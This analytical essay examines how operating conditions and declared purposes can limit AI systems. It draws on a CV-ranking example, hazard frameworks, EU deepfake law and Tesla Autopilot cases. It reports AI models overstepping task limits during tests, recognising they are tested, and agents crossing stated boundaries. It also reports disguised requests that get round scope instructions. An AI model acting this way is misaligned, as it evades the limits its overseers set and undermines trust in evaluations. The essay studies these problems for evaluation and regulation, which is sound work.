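An evaluator who had only asked Mythos 5 questions would have concluded that it understood the limits of its task and would respect them. Most public benchmarks consist of questions. If customers will use a model for long tasks with little supervision, its scores on questions about good behaviour are poor evidence of how it will behave during those tasks.

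The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it recognised the simulation too often, and they suspect that one newer Claude model did well partly because it realised it was being tested. They still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5 often labelled real people as simulated without good grounds, and some models also say they are in a simulation during ordinary deployment. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will misbehave only in tests because it explained its behaviour by saying it was in one.

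### Which conditions a test report should state

AISI published the fact that the internet was on and the filters were off, which anyone reading its result needs to know. Formal rules on reporting are less complete. The Act's documentation rules require a provider to name its metrics and justify them, and ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, an international guide to testing AI-based systems, calls for that justification to be based on the model's risks. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues propose that providers also document how they chose the test data, how they stratified it and how they estimated uncertainty.

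The European standard meant to fill in the details, prEN 18229-2, was still being drafted in January 2026. It should cover how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics, and what to record. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to concentrate on procedure, as existing international standards do, and to leave the hard choices to providers.

The two main examples suggest what a useful report would contain:

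| Condition | AISI's test of Mythos 5 | The ranking company's test |
|---|---|---|
| Version and safeguards | Cyber classifiers off | The version on sale, including any block on German CVs |
| Tools and access | Open internet | One job description and one CV at a time, as text |
| Instructions | No specific ban on social engineering; some prompts misconfigured | The company's scoring instructions |
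| Sample | 43 runs with Mythos 5, out of 122 in total | 3,000 applications, with the number of employers and vacancies |
| Links between tests | Later agents used what an earlier one had left online | Applications for the same vacancy |
| Share of real use that the tests resemble | Unknown | 70% in the calculation, but unknown before sale |

Testers also need to check that the actual conditions matched the stated ones. In four other incidents, Claude was told during an outside partner's tests that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A report based on the test plan would have described those conditions wrongly. Anthropic confirmed the number of incidents by scanning its records, with Claude reviewing 9.2 million transcripts.

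The last row of the table matters most for the overall error rate, but the ranking company cannot complete it alone because only employers know how many of their applications are in German or for nursing jobs. Schnurr recommends that deployers and providers regularly exchange feedback about changes in inputs and surroundings, and that everyone who uses the system receive updated instructions. He thinks this would also make risks easier to assess before sale, since a provider would no longer have to guess every use in advance. But an employer that reports German applications admits that it ignored the instructions, so the company may get the least information about the uses it most needs to test.

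## Can operating conditions be written and enforced for a general-purpose model?

The ranking company can write operating conditions for its tool because the tool has a single use. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models need an ODD too. She observes that most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties and ignore the conditions in which people will use it. Without those conditions, she argues, a general model's risks are impossible to assess, because every application adds its own risks and there are too many applications to cover.

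She compares this with aviation, where an authority certifies a particular aircraft design against specific requirements. No standard procedure exists for approving a "generic" vehicle for every domain. She thinks it would be unproductive to insist that evaluators first learn how to assess a general model for all conceivable tasks. A developer that wants people to use its model in several fields should do a separate risk assessment for each.

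Sceptics of declared purpose start from the same difficulty, but they limit the safety claim to a few severe harms, while Khlaaf limits it to an application. Her approach can therefore cover everyday harms such as unfair rankings. It also covers harm from a system that works exactly as intended, because she objects to equating safety with doing what a system's makers want. For example, a ranking tool could match CVs to job descriptions perfectly and still exclude people with unusual career paths.

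### Five categories and a table of hazards

Khlaaf's ODD has five categories, which could apply to the ranking tool as follows:

| Category | What it covers | In the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Application domain | The field of use, such as health, law or manufacturing | Recruitment for software jobs in Ireland |
| Users and agents | Everyone with a part in the system, including the people it judges and the people who oversee it | Recruiters, applicants, and people whose CVs the company used for testing |
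| Vector | The part of the system through which a hazard arises or spreads | The CVs, the language model, the company's scoring, the list on the recruiter's screen |
| Protected characteristics | Features such as race, age, disability and language | Any of them could affect a ranking |
| Assets | What an organisation has to protect, such as data, money and staff | Applicants' personal data and the employer's hiring budget |

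Assessors work through the categories in combination. Counting only the main entries, Khlaaf lists 17 domains, 8 kinds of user or agent, 6 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets:

17 × 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 108,528

An assessor who fixes the domain first has 6,384 combinations left and can quickly dismiss many of them. The count is crude, but it helps explain why she wants the developer to choose an application before assessing the risk.

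One row of Khlaaf's sample hazard table covers software that classifies skin cancer. The hazard comes from training data in which some groups are missing or too few, and it takes effect when somebody uses the software on a patient whose skin is not white. She lists human health as the domain, the end user as the agent, training data as the vector, race as the protected characteristic and data as the asset. The possible effect is that the software misses a cancer or labels it benign.

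The assessor then rates the hazard's severity and likelihood, proposes a safeguard and rates the hazard again, repeating this until no undesirable risk remains. In a template at the end of the paper, Khlaaf codes the skin-cancer hazard as 2B, which means "critical" and "probable". She doesn't explain how she chose "probable" and leaves methods for estimating likelihood to later research, which is a serious gap for anyone making a safety claim. The ODD helps a developer find the hazard, but tests are still needed to learn how often it causes harm.

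The ranking company could write a similar row about career breaks. If the language model learned mostly from CVs without gaps, it might rank a mother returning to work after five years near the bottom. The protected characteristics would be sex and maternity. The company could test pairs of CVs that differ only in the gap.

Khlaaf also asks what a human overseer is for, and lists possible roles including correcting mistakes, slowing a process down and taking responsibility. The ranking company's declaration requires a recruiter to read each application before rejecting it, but doesn't specify which of these roles the recruiter has. A recruiter who is there to correct mistakes needs time and the authority to overrule the list, and would be a much stronger safeguard than one who is there only to take responsibility, which requires neither.

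An assessor can use Khlaaf's categories, such as "human health", to decide where to look for hazards, but the categories do not set limits that a sensor or software could use to determine when the system should stop. Anyone applying her scheme has to add such limits, like the minimum and maximum CV length in the ranking tool's ODD or the maximum rainfall in a carmaker's.

### The same words for different purposes

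The main objection to an ODD for a general-purpose model is that the model can't detect some of the ODD's most important conditions. A car can measure rain and its own speed, but a language model receives text, which often doesn't reveal why somebody wants the answer.

Suppose a user of the general assistant uploads five CVs and asks which is the strongest. The vendor forbids this if the user is a recruiter choosing whom to interview, but would have no reason to object if the user is a careers tutor preparing a lesson. Both might send exactly the same files and words, so the request alone doesn't show whether the use is forbidden.

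The vendor could train a filter to look for clues, such as a company name or a closing date. But if the forbidden use is rare, even a good filter will mostly stop innocent people. Suppose 500 of every 100,000 requests are for recruitment, and the filter catches 95% of those but also blocks 2% of everything else. It would stop 475 recruitment requests and 1,990 others, so the share of blocked requests that were really for recruitment would be:

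475 ÷ (475 + 1,990) ≈ 19%

A vendor may accept that cost to prevent a catastrophe, but probably not to keep recruiters away from an office assistant.

Users sometimes state their purpose, but that helps less than one might expect. Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, wrote 500 conversations in which a user describes a serious illness, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for advice on medication. Two follow-up messages pursue the same plan in other terms, for example as an educational or hypothetical question. A student could innocently ask what dose of an antibiotic doctors usually prescribe, but the same question is part of a dangerous plan when it comes from somebody who has just described a dental abscess and a swollen face.

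The researchers ran the conversations on eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first answers and 63.0% of second answers. Of the conversations that began with a safe answer, 61.4% later became unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at 96.2%, and Grok 4.3 had the lowest, at 24.4%. The models had no operator instructions or tools, so a finished health product might do better. But the result weakens the case for expecting a model to keep to a limit on purpose once the purpose is clear.

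### Restricting the product instead of the model

Defenders of operating conditions can reply that a developer should restrict the product and leave the model general. The ranking company's customers never see a text box, so a recruiter can't ask the tool for medical advice. The company also doesn't have to guess why somebody uploaded the CVs, because the product only ranks them.

*Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026) proposes doing this systematically, by placing an interface between an AI system and the field where it works. The interface would hold the field's technical, legal and institutional constraints in a form the system can use. This is more practical than listing every constraint for the model itself, but it restricts only the product that uses the interface, and the same language model remains available through a general assistant.

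A developer can also restrict users, tools and data. It can check an organisation's identity before giving access, as Anthropic does for Mythos 5.1, or withhold a tool that sends emails so that the assistant can't send rejections by itself. These limits work even when the model misunderstands a request. For example, an assistant with no connection to the personnel database can't reveal salaries from it, however somebody words the request.

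The system could also decline, or warn the user, when a request falls outside its domain. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) includes this in a framework for high-risk AI, a category that it says includes software that sorts CVs. The paper's definition of the ODD is close to the one carmakers use, but adds the digital environment, data sources, types of interaction with users, tasks and applicable law to location and the physical environment.

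Under their framework, a system should detect inputs that are rare in its training data or absent from it. It should then tell the user that its answer has little statistical support, or give no answer. It should also detect when the world has changed so much that its training data can no longer be trusted. This could alert the ranking company once applicants begin to write their CVs with chatbots.

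Training data is an awkward boundary for a language model, though. The model inside the ranking tool was probably trained on a great deal of German text and many descriptions of nursing jobs, so a German nurse's CV may resemble its training data. But the company has never tested how well the tool ranks such CVs. The company should compare each input with its own test data, which it knows, rather than with the training data of a model somebody else built.

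A system can decline tasks without becoming much less useful. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) examined 12 models acting as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, in 144 simulated high-stakes scenarios. It reports that adding instructions about when to quit made the agents substantially safer with little loss of helpfulness. Those instructions still depend on the agent detecting when it should stop.

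### Do written instructions hold?

Many companies restrict a general model simply by giving it written instructions before the user's message. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well this works. They wrote instructions for 21 assistants, including a human-resources helper and a medical scheduler, listing what each should do, what it must refuse and how to refuse. They then sent each assistant questions within its job and 3,351 factual exam questions outside it. In a harder version, another model rewrote the exam questions to look like part of the job.

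The results for five models, in English, were:

| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The best models of 2025 followed their instructions most of the time, so written limits have some value. But compliance varied greatly between models, and a developer that tested only plain questions would have missed most of that variation. Answering one disguised question also made a model more likely to answer another. After the human-resources assistant built on Llama-3.3 had answered one, its refusal rate for such questions fell from 68.9% to 2.8%.

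Adding a reminder after the user's message that told the model to return to its instructions raised Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4.2% to 85.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 96.7% of legitimate questions without the reminder, but only 56.6% with it. A company would need to test the reminder on its own model before relying on it.

The exam questions were also far from each assistant's job. A ranking tool's real boundary cases are much closer to its job, such as an application for a role that is half software and half sales. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) estimates that eight newer agents stayed within a stated boundary in 34.4% to 86.7% of security tasks that they could complete only by crossing it.

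Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter tested whether instructions could keep a general-purpose model from acting as a medical device, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines one. The FDA regulates some software that advises clinicians as a medical device, but not all of it. Its guidance assumes, for instance, that clinicians cannot properly review software's advice in a time-critical emergency, so software that gives such advice is more likely to count as a device.

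The researchers posed as a clinician who described a case to GPT-4 or Llama-3, asked for advice, and asked again as the case developed. They gave the models one or more examples of answers that would not count as device output, and ran every combination five times because the answers vary. Both models still gave device-like advice across a broad range of cases, most of all in emergencies, as Weissman explains in Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*. For a probable cardiac arrest, both suggested calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander could do. But both also recommended oxygen, and Llama-3 recommended an intravenous catheter.

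Both models are now old, and the results from *OffTopicEval* suggest that better ones might follow such instructions more closely. Weissman says developers could find better ways to keep a model to its approved use, or regulators could create an approval for "generalized" decision support that isn't tied to one condition. He thinks the second would probably be easier, but adds that nobody yet knows how to ensure safety across so broad a range of uses, which is why Khlaaf wants an ODD.

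### Fewer disclaimers

If a model answers a question outside its declared scope, it can at least tell the user so. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models do this. They collected 500 medical questions based on real internet searches, 100 in each of five areas, and 1,500 medical images. In early 2025 they sent each item three times to models released since 2022. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer explicitly stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to advise, so a suggestion to see a doctor did not count.

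| Release year of the models | Answers to medical questions with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (one model) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

Disclaimers also became rarer in the image tests, but by how much is unclear. Sharma and colleagues give an average of 1.05% for 2025, but their own rates for individual models average about 10%, because Gemini 2.0 Flash still added many disclaimers. Across all the image tests, the more accurate models used fewer disclaimers. These models still make mistakes, and their users have less warning of them, although a developer might see fewer disclaimers as reasonable for a more accurate model.

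In a larger study from November 2026, *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues put questions about 19 mental-health cases to 41 models and collected 35,055 answers. About 11% of the answers carried a disclaimer, but the rate showed no clear pattern by model generation, which complicates the trend. Twenty-one models included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%.

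GPT-3.5 Turbo's disclaimer rate also differed between the two studies. It was 80.7% on Sharma and colleagues' mental-health questions, but 4% to 24% in the newer study, depending on who seemed to be asking. The wording of the questions may therefore matter as much as the age of the model. Neither study supports relying on disclaimers to mark the limits of a declared scope.

Flathers and colleagues wrote each case as a clinician's notes, as a relative's description and as a patient's own account. The models advised seeing a professional in 95% of answers to patients and relatives, but in 66% of answers to clinicians. When the question was open-ended, they recommended lisdexamfetamine, a drug for binge-eating disorder, in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients. So the models adjust to the kind of user, which is one of Khlaaf's categories, but they could identify the user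 only by the style of the writing, which anyone can imitate.

### What people use general assistants for

Usage data show that practice has moved far from the developers' exclusions. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reported from OpenAI's figures that more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health every day. Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* covers the same OpenAI report, though its headline wrongly limits the figure to Americans. It reports that one in four of more than 800 million regular users, or about 200 million people, asks about health care each week.

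Much of this use would fit any sensible declaration of scope. People ask ChatGPT to explain a medical bill or compare insurance plans, and a mistake in these tasks seldom injures anyone. But some also use it to diagnose themselves or manage their own care. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review from October 2026, reports that general models carry statements against use for clinical decisions, but that the public increasingly uses them to make such decisions.

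Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the FDA should regulate ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's dedicated health product, as a medical device. They say its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms, however OpenAI describes it. Their argument is stronger for a product with "Health" in its name than for a general assistant that people sometimes ask about a rash.

Actual use also differs from what developers test. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing account for nearly 80% of conversations, and programming for a relatively small share. The scores on Google's model card for Gemma 4 are mainly for mathematics, coding and exams. People may use Gemma differently from ChatGPT, so the comparison is loose, but a developer that wanted its tests to resemble ordinary use would need many more tests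 of everyday advice.

The mix of uses can change quickly. According to Anthropic (2026), personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on its Claude website and app between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because some students were on holiday. A test set that matched November's use would have been noticeably out of date by February.

Developers that run their own models can see such changes. In its June usage report, Anthropic (2026) described sampling conversations often enough to follow use by the hour and labelling what each conversation produced. The assistant's vendor could not tell from a label such as "ranked list" whether the user was a recruiter or a tutor. But if it found thousands of ranked lists of CVs every week, it would know that its exclusion of recruitment was failing, even if it could not identify every case.

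### Which conditions software can enforce

How well a condition can be enforced depends on the product as well as on the condition:

| Condition | The ranking tool | A general assistant run by its vendor | A model people download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, length and format of the input | Software | Software, but strict limits would make it much less general | Only if the deployer adds a check |
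| Tools and connected data | Software | Software, unless users paste the data in themselves | The deployer decides |
| Who the user is | Login, plus a contract with the employer | Identity or age checks; a claimed occupation is hard to verify | Not at all, once somebody has a copy |
| Purpose of the request | Mostly through the product's design | Contract, with partial detection | Licence, if it restricts use |
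| What people do with the answer | Contract; software can record which applications a recruiter opened | Contract, usually with no way to notice a breach | Licence at most, and often nothing |

Instructions to the model work automatically, unlike contract terms, but they are not reliable in the way that a software check on the length of a CV is. A developer that depends on them should report how often the model followed them when requests were disguised and in long conversations.

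Khlaaf is therefore right that a developer can write an ODD for a system built on a general model, and the ranking company can enforce most of its own. The vendor of the general assistant can enforce limits on tools, data and access, but keeping the assistant out of recruitment depends on what users intend to do with it, and the vendor can mostly only forbid that use. A developer can treat a condition as a real limit in a safety claim if software enforces the condition and the developer has tested the enforcement. If the condition is only in a contract, the developer should also test what happens when people break it, as recruiters do when they reject applicants without reading their applications.

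## What does the developer owe when use goes outside the declaration?

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and its instructions forbid recruiters from rejecting anyone without reading their application. If recruiters routinely do this anyway, the company might have a duty to warn employers against it, to design the tool to make applications harder to skip, to watch for the practice after sale and correct it, or to compensate applicants who are harmed. These duties come from different laws, so the company may have one without the others.

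| Duty | European law on AI | American law on cars |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | AI Act, Article 13, for high-risk systems | State product-liability law |
| Design against misuse | AI Act, Article 9, for high-risk systems; Article 5 for certain sexual material | State product-liability law; federal vehicle-safety law |
| Monitor and correct | AI Act, Articles 20 and 72, for high-risk systems; Article 5 for certain sexual material | Federal vehicle-safety law, through recalls |
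| Compensate | Product Liability Directive; national law | State product-liability law |

Most of the AI Act's duties in this table concern high-risk systems, so they do not yet bind the ranking company. But a provider can breach Article 5 through what its system produces, whatever purpose it declared.

### The ban on sexual deepfake systems

Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Under Article 5(1a), which the European Union added in July, a provider may not offer a system intended to produce such material, or a system with another purpose if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The law firm Cooley points out that systems already on the market are not exempt.

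Suppose a vendor advertises a photo editor to clothing shops. The editor changes pictures in response to typed requests, and the vendor's terms forbid nudity. A user uploads a photo of a colleague and asks the editor to remove her clothes.

The vendor is in breach only if the editor's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make such a picture reasonably foreseeable. This test covers nearly everything a generative system produces, but probably not a picture a user assembles by hand with ordinary cropping tools.

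The vendor would find it hard to claim that it had not foreseen this use. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The researchers found 50 members, including 46 women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, though that total includes people whose names merely remained in search results. They found manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women. Even those eight cases are good evidence that people use image tools to make such images.

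The output must also be reproducible. The Act doesn't define "reproducible", but the requirement seems meant to exclude a result that nobody can obtain again. If the editor undresses people in one attempt out of three, the output surely meets the condition. A result that appears once in 10,000 attempts is much harder to classify.

The user must also be able to get the output without "significant technical modification". Rewording a request or changing a setting is not significant, but retraining the editor on thousands of new images probably is. A small file of extra weights, trained by someone else, is a harder case because any user can download and attach it in a minute. It may change the system a lot with very little effort from the user, and the Act doesn't specify whether the size of the change or the user's effort matters.

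If all these conditions hold, Article 5(1a) requires the vendor to have reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct any misuse it observes or learns of from reports. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) stresses that capability alone does not trigger the ban, so a vendor may sell a powerful image editor if its safeguards meet this standard.

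### Which safeguards count

Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse, and acting on notices from the public. The measures should be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material, including when users get round them in foreseeable ways.

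The recital is more lenient than the article, which requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output. Suppose the editor's filter misses one forbidden request in 200, and that attempts are independent. The chance that a user who tries 500 times gets at least one picture is:

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

The vendor could argue that it had sufficiently reduced the likelihood, since 99.5% of attempts fail. A victim could reply that a user who keeps trying will nearly always succeed. Recitals help courts interpret an article but cannot override it, so the victim has the better argument unless the vendor also notices the repeated attempts and closes the account.

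The vendor's terms of use would not protect it. Usage restrictions are one item on the recital's long list, and William Fry thinks a provider would struggle to show that contract terms alone are adequate. The structure of Article 5(1a) is stronger support for this than the list. Its alternative test covers systems intended for another purpose, so a vendor that proves its editor was meant for clothing shops has rebutted only the allegation that it intended the prohibited use.

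Declaring that a system is only for lawful intimate images is not enough. Under recital 12, a provider that intends its system for consensual images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. An "I have permission" checkbox would probably not be reliable enough, because the user could tick it without the depicted person knowing.

The ban therefore covers much more than apps sold for undressing people. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reads it as covering general-purpose generative AI without reasonable safeguards, and advises providers to prioritize filtering training data, classifying inputs and outputs, and moderating content. An authority can test all of these measures. For systems within its remit, the AI Office can order a provider to explain its system and give access to it, so an official could try a forbidden request as well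 as read the provider's policy against it.

A business that uses the editor has a much lighter duty. It breaches the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of producing the forbidden material. An advertising agency that edits catalogue photos with an unsafe tool does not breach Article 5 if the tool accidentally produces a nude picture, though the tool's vendor may.

### Open-weight releases

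A vendor that hosts its editor can improve a filter for every customer on the same day, but a developer that has published its model's weights cannot change the copies people have downloaded.

Recital 12 explicitly allows for this difference in correction but not in prevention. After somebody circumvents the safeguards, the developer must take corrective measures that are reasonable given its "release and distribution strategy", with open-source releases as the example. A developer that knows it will be able to correct little after release has more reason to build protection into the weights beforehand. This reasoning is stronger than a developer's possible argument that its preventive measures need only be reasonable for a system it does not control.

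For example, the developer could remove nude images from the training data. A separate filter that users can delete by changing one line of code would be a poor substitute, since deleting it is foreseeable and requires no significant modification.

It is also unclear whether the ban covers bare weights. Article 5 applies to AI systems, and elsewhere the Act says a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A developer that uploads only weights could claim that the provider is whoever later builds an app around them. The recital's mention of open-source releases suggests that legislators expected the ban to cover some of them, but Shultz and colleagues asked that the rules also cover misuse of open-weight models. Berliner Zeitung's *KI-Nacktbilder sind seit 2. Dezember EU-weit verboten* lists the treatment of locally installed models and action against providers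 outside the EU among the unsettled questions.

The Commission may answer some of this in guidelines, whose draft is open for comment until 8 January 2027. The Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* also announced its first inquiries on the day the ban took effect. The Commission sent them to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under the Digital Services Act, so they concern the distribution of such apps more than their design. Breaching the AI Act's ban itself carries a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

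The duty to correct has no deadline. Shultz and colleagues contrast the EU's rules with newer ones in the United States and Britain that require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours. Those rules cover images already online, and retraining a model may take longer. But a developer that hosts its system can usually block a particular request within hours, and the guidelines could note this.

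### A narrow set of harms

The ban on intimate material covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It excludes cartoons, and edits to existing intimate pictures that leave the exposure and the activity unchanged. It would also usually exclude a realistic picture of the colleague in her underwear, even if she found the picture humiliating. Nor would Article 5(1a) require the vendor to prevent someone from using the same editor to fake a photo of her stealing from the office till.

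Recital 14 defends the narrow scope as protecting free expression and the freedom to run a business. The narrow scope is also practical, because a filter can often recognise a forbidden picture from the picture itself, without the vendor knowing why the user wants it. A request to compare CVs, by contrast, doesn't show a general assistant whether the use is forbidden. Consent doesn't show in a picture either, so a system for consensual images needs separate proof of it.

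The approach could extend to other outputs that are harmful in nearly every setting, such as working instructions for a nerve agent. It would work poorly for unfair rankings, because the same ranking may be acceptable for one purpose and harmful for another.

### Autopilot outside its designed conditions

No authority has yet had time to apply the safeguards test in Article 5(1a), but American investigators and courts have considered a similar question for a decade. It concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while a person supervises. Tesla's manual said that Autopilot's steering feature, Autosteer, was for controlled-access highways, which have ramps and no crossing traffic, but the cars let drivers switch it on elsewhere.

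In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot regulate carmakers, found that Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

The board blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention. It said Autopilot's design had also contributed by letting the Tesla driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. Although Tesla had warned drivers, the board recommended in 2017 that Tesla and five other carmakers add safeguards to confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

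A very similar crash killed another Tesla driver in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. Tesla told the NTSB that operational design domain (ODD) limits did not apply to a driver-assistance system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. This position applies the documentation view to a car, and it is hard to reconcile with SAE J3016, under which driver-assistance features also have ODDs. The NTSB's 2020 report listed Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to its designed conditions as a contributing factor, and criticised the regulator, NHTSA, for having no method of checking such safeguards.

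NHTSA can seek a recall, and it opened an investigation in August 2021 after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes and analysed 467 of them in detail:

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 |
| The car left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet | 145 |
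| The car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer | 111 |

The frontal crashes killed 14 people. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data, the driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. NHTSA concluded that drivers expected more of Autopilot than it could do, and that this gap "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". NHTSA thus treated the misuse as something Tesla should have designed for.

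These are counts, so they cannot show whether Autopilot crashes more often per mile than a person driving without it. They probably also leave out many crashes, because Tesla mostly received automatic data when an airbag or similar device went off, and NHTSA estimated that airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-reported crashes. A manufacturer that monitors only severe crashes will learn late about misuse that usually causes minor ones.

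In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. Tesla accepted in its recall notice that Autosteer's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse, although it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. A software update made the alerts more prominent, added checks for drivers who used Autosteer off controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could still use Autosteer off those highways, although the NTSB's advice suggested confining it to them. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked, partly because updated cars had crashed and drivers could reverse part of the remedy.

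### The Benavides verdict

Neither the NTSB nor NHTSA can award compensation. The question of compensation went to a federal jury in Miami after a crash in Key Largo in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing nearby, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

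The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn of its dangers. They said Tesla had built the system for controlled-access highways, let drivers use it elsewhere, and oversold it. Tesla replied that McGee was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed, and that no car at the time could have prevented the crash.

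On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the compensation at $129 million and added punitive damages of $200 million against Tesla, whose total was therefore:

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to set the verdict aside or order a new trial.

Juries give no reasons, so the verdict contains no explicit finding about foreseeable misuse. But under Florida's standard test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. McGee went against Tesla's instructions, and the jury still found Tesla partly responsible. One verdict doesn't bind other juries, and the size of the punitive award reflects how this jury judged Tesla's conduct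 more than what foreseeable misuse usually costs.

### How ISO 21448 treats misuse

ISO 21448, a standard for carmakers published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise even though no part has broken. For example, a camera that mistakes a white lorry for bright sky may be working as designed. The standard calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

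Misuse can be direct or indirect. Direct misuse could itself lead to a hazard, as when a driver switches on a motorway feature on a city street. Indirect misuse makes a hazard harder to control or its effects worse, as when the driver looks at a phone. McGee's crash involved both. The distinction helps with design because the remedies differ. A map can stop a feature from starting on the wrong road, while a camera that tracks the driver's eyes is more useful against phone use.

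A manufacturer following the standard looks for reasons people would misuse a feature, such as confusion or too much trust in it. It then assesses the risk, changes the design if necessary, tests the result and monitors cars in use. The aim is to reduce both known and unknown hazardous situations.

ISO 21448 excludes what it calls feature abuse, deliberate conduct that plainly violates the intended use. A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand probably falls into that category. The notes to the draft European standard on AI risk management instead count intentional misuse as foreseeable misuse. That approach suits AI better, because many people who misuse a language model or an image editor do so on purpose. ISO 21448 is also voluntary, so a carmaker doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it, though a court may use the standard as evidence of what a careful manufacturer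 would have done.

### The Product Liability Directive

The AI Act lets authorities fine a provider but gives injured people no general right to compensation. In the EU, that right comes mainly from national law and the new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet.

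An injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between the two, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume some of this in technically difficult cases. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its instructions and its "reasonably foreseeable use".

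A recital in the directive extends foreseeable use to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, though the directive doesn't use the AI Act's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The recital's examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. Under the same recital, warnings cannot by themselves make an otherwise defective product safe.

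Suppose a company sells melanoma software for use on adults, and a doctor uses it on a 15-year-old. The doctor enters the patient's age, as the software requires, and the software wrongly labels a cancer benign. The company would point to its instructions. The patient would reply that the company could have foreseen that doctors would use the software on teenagers, and could easily have made it reject anyone whose entered age was under 18. The patient has a strong case, though it would be weaker if the software had rejected the true age and the doctor had then entered a false one.

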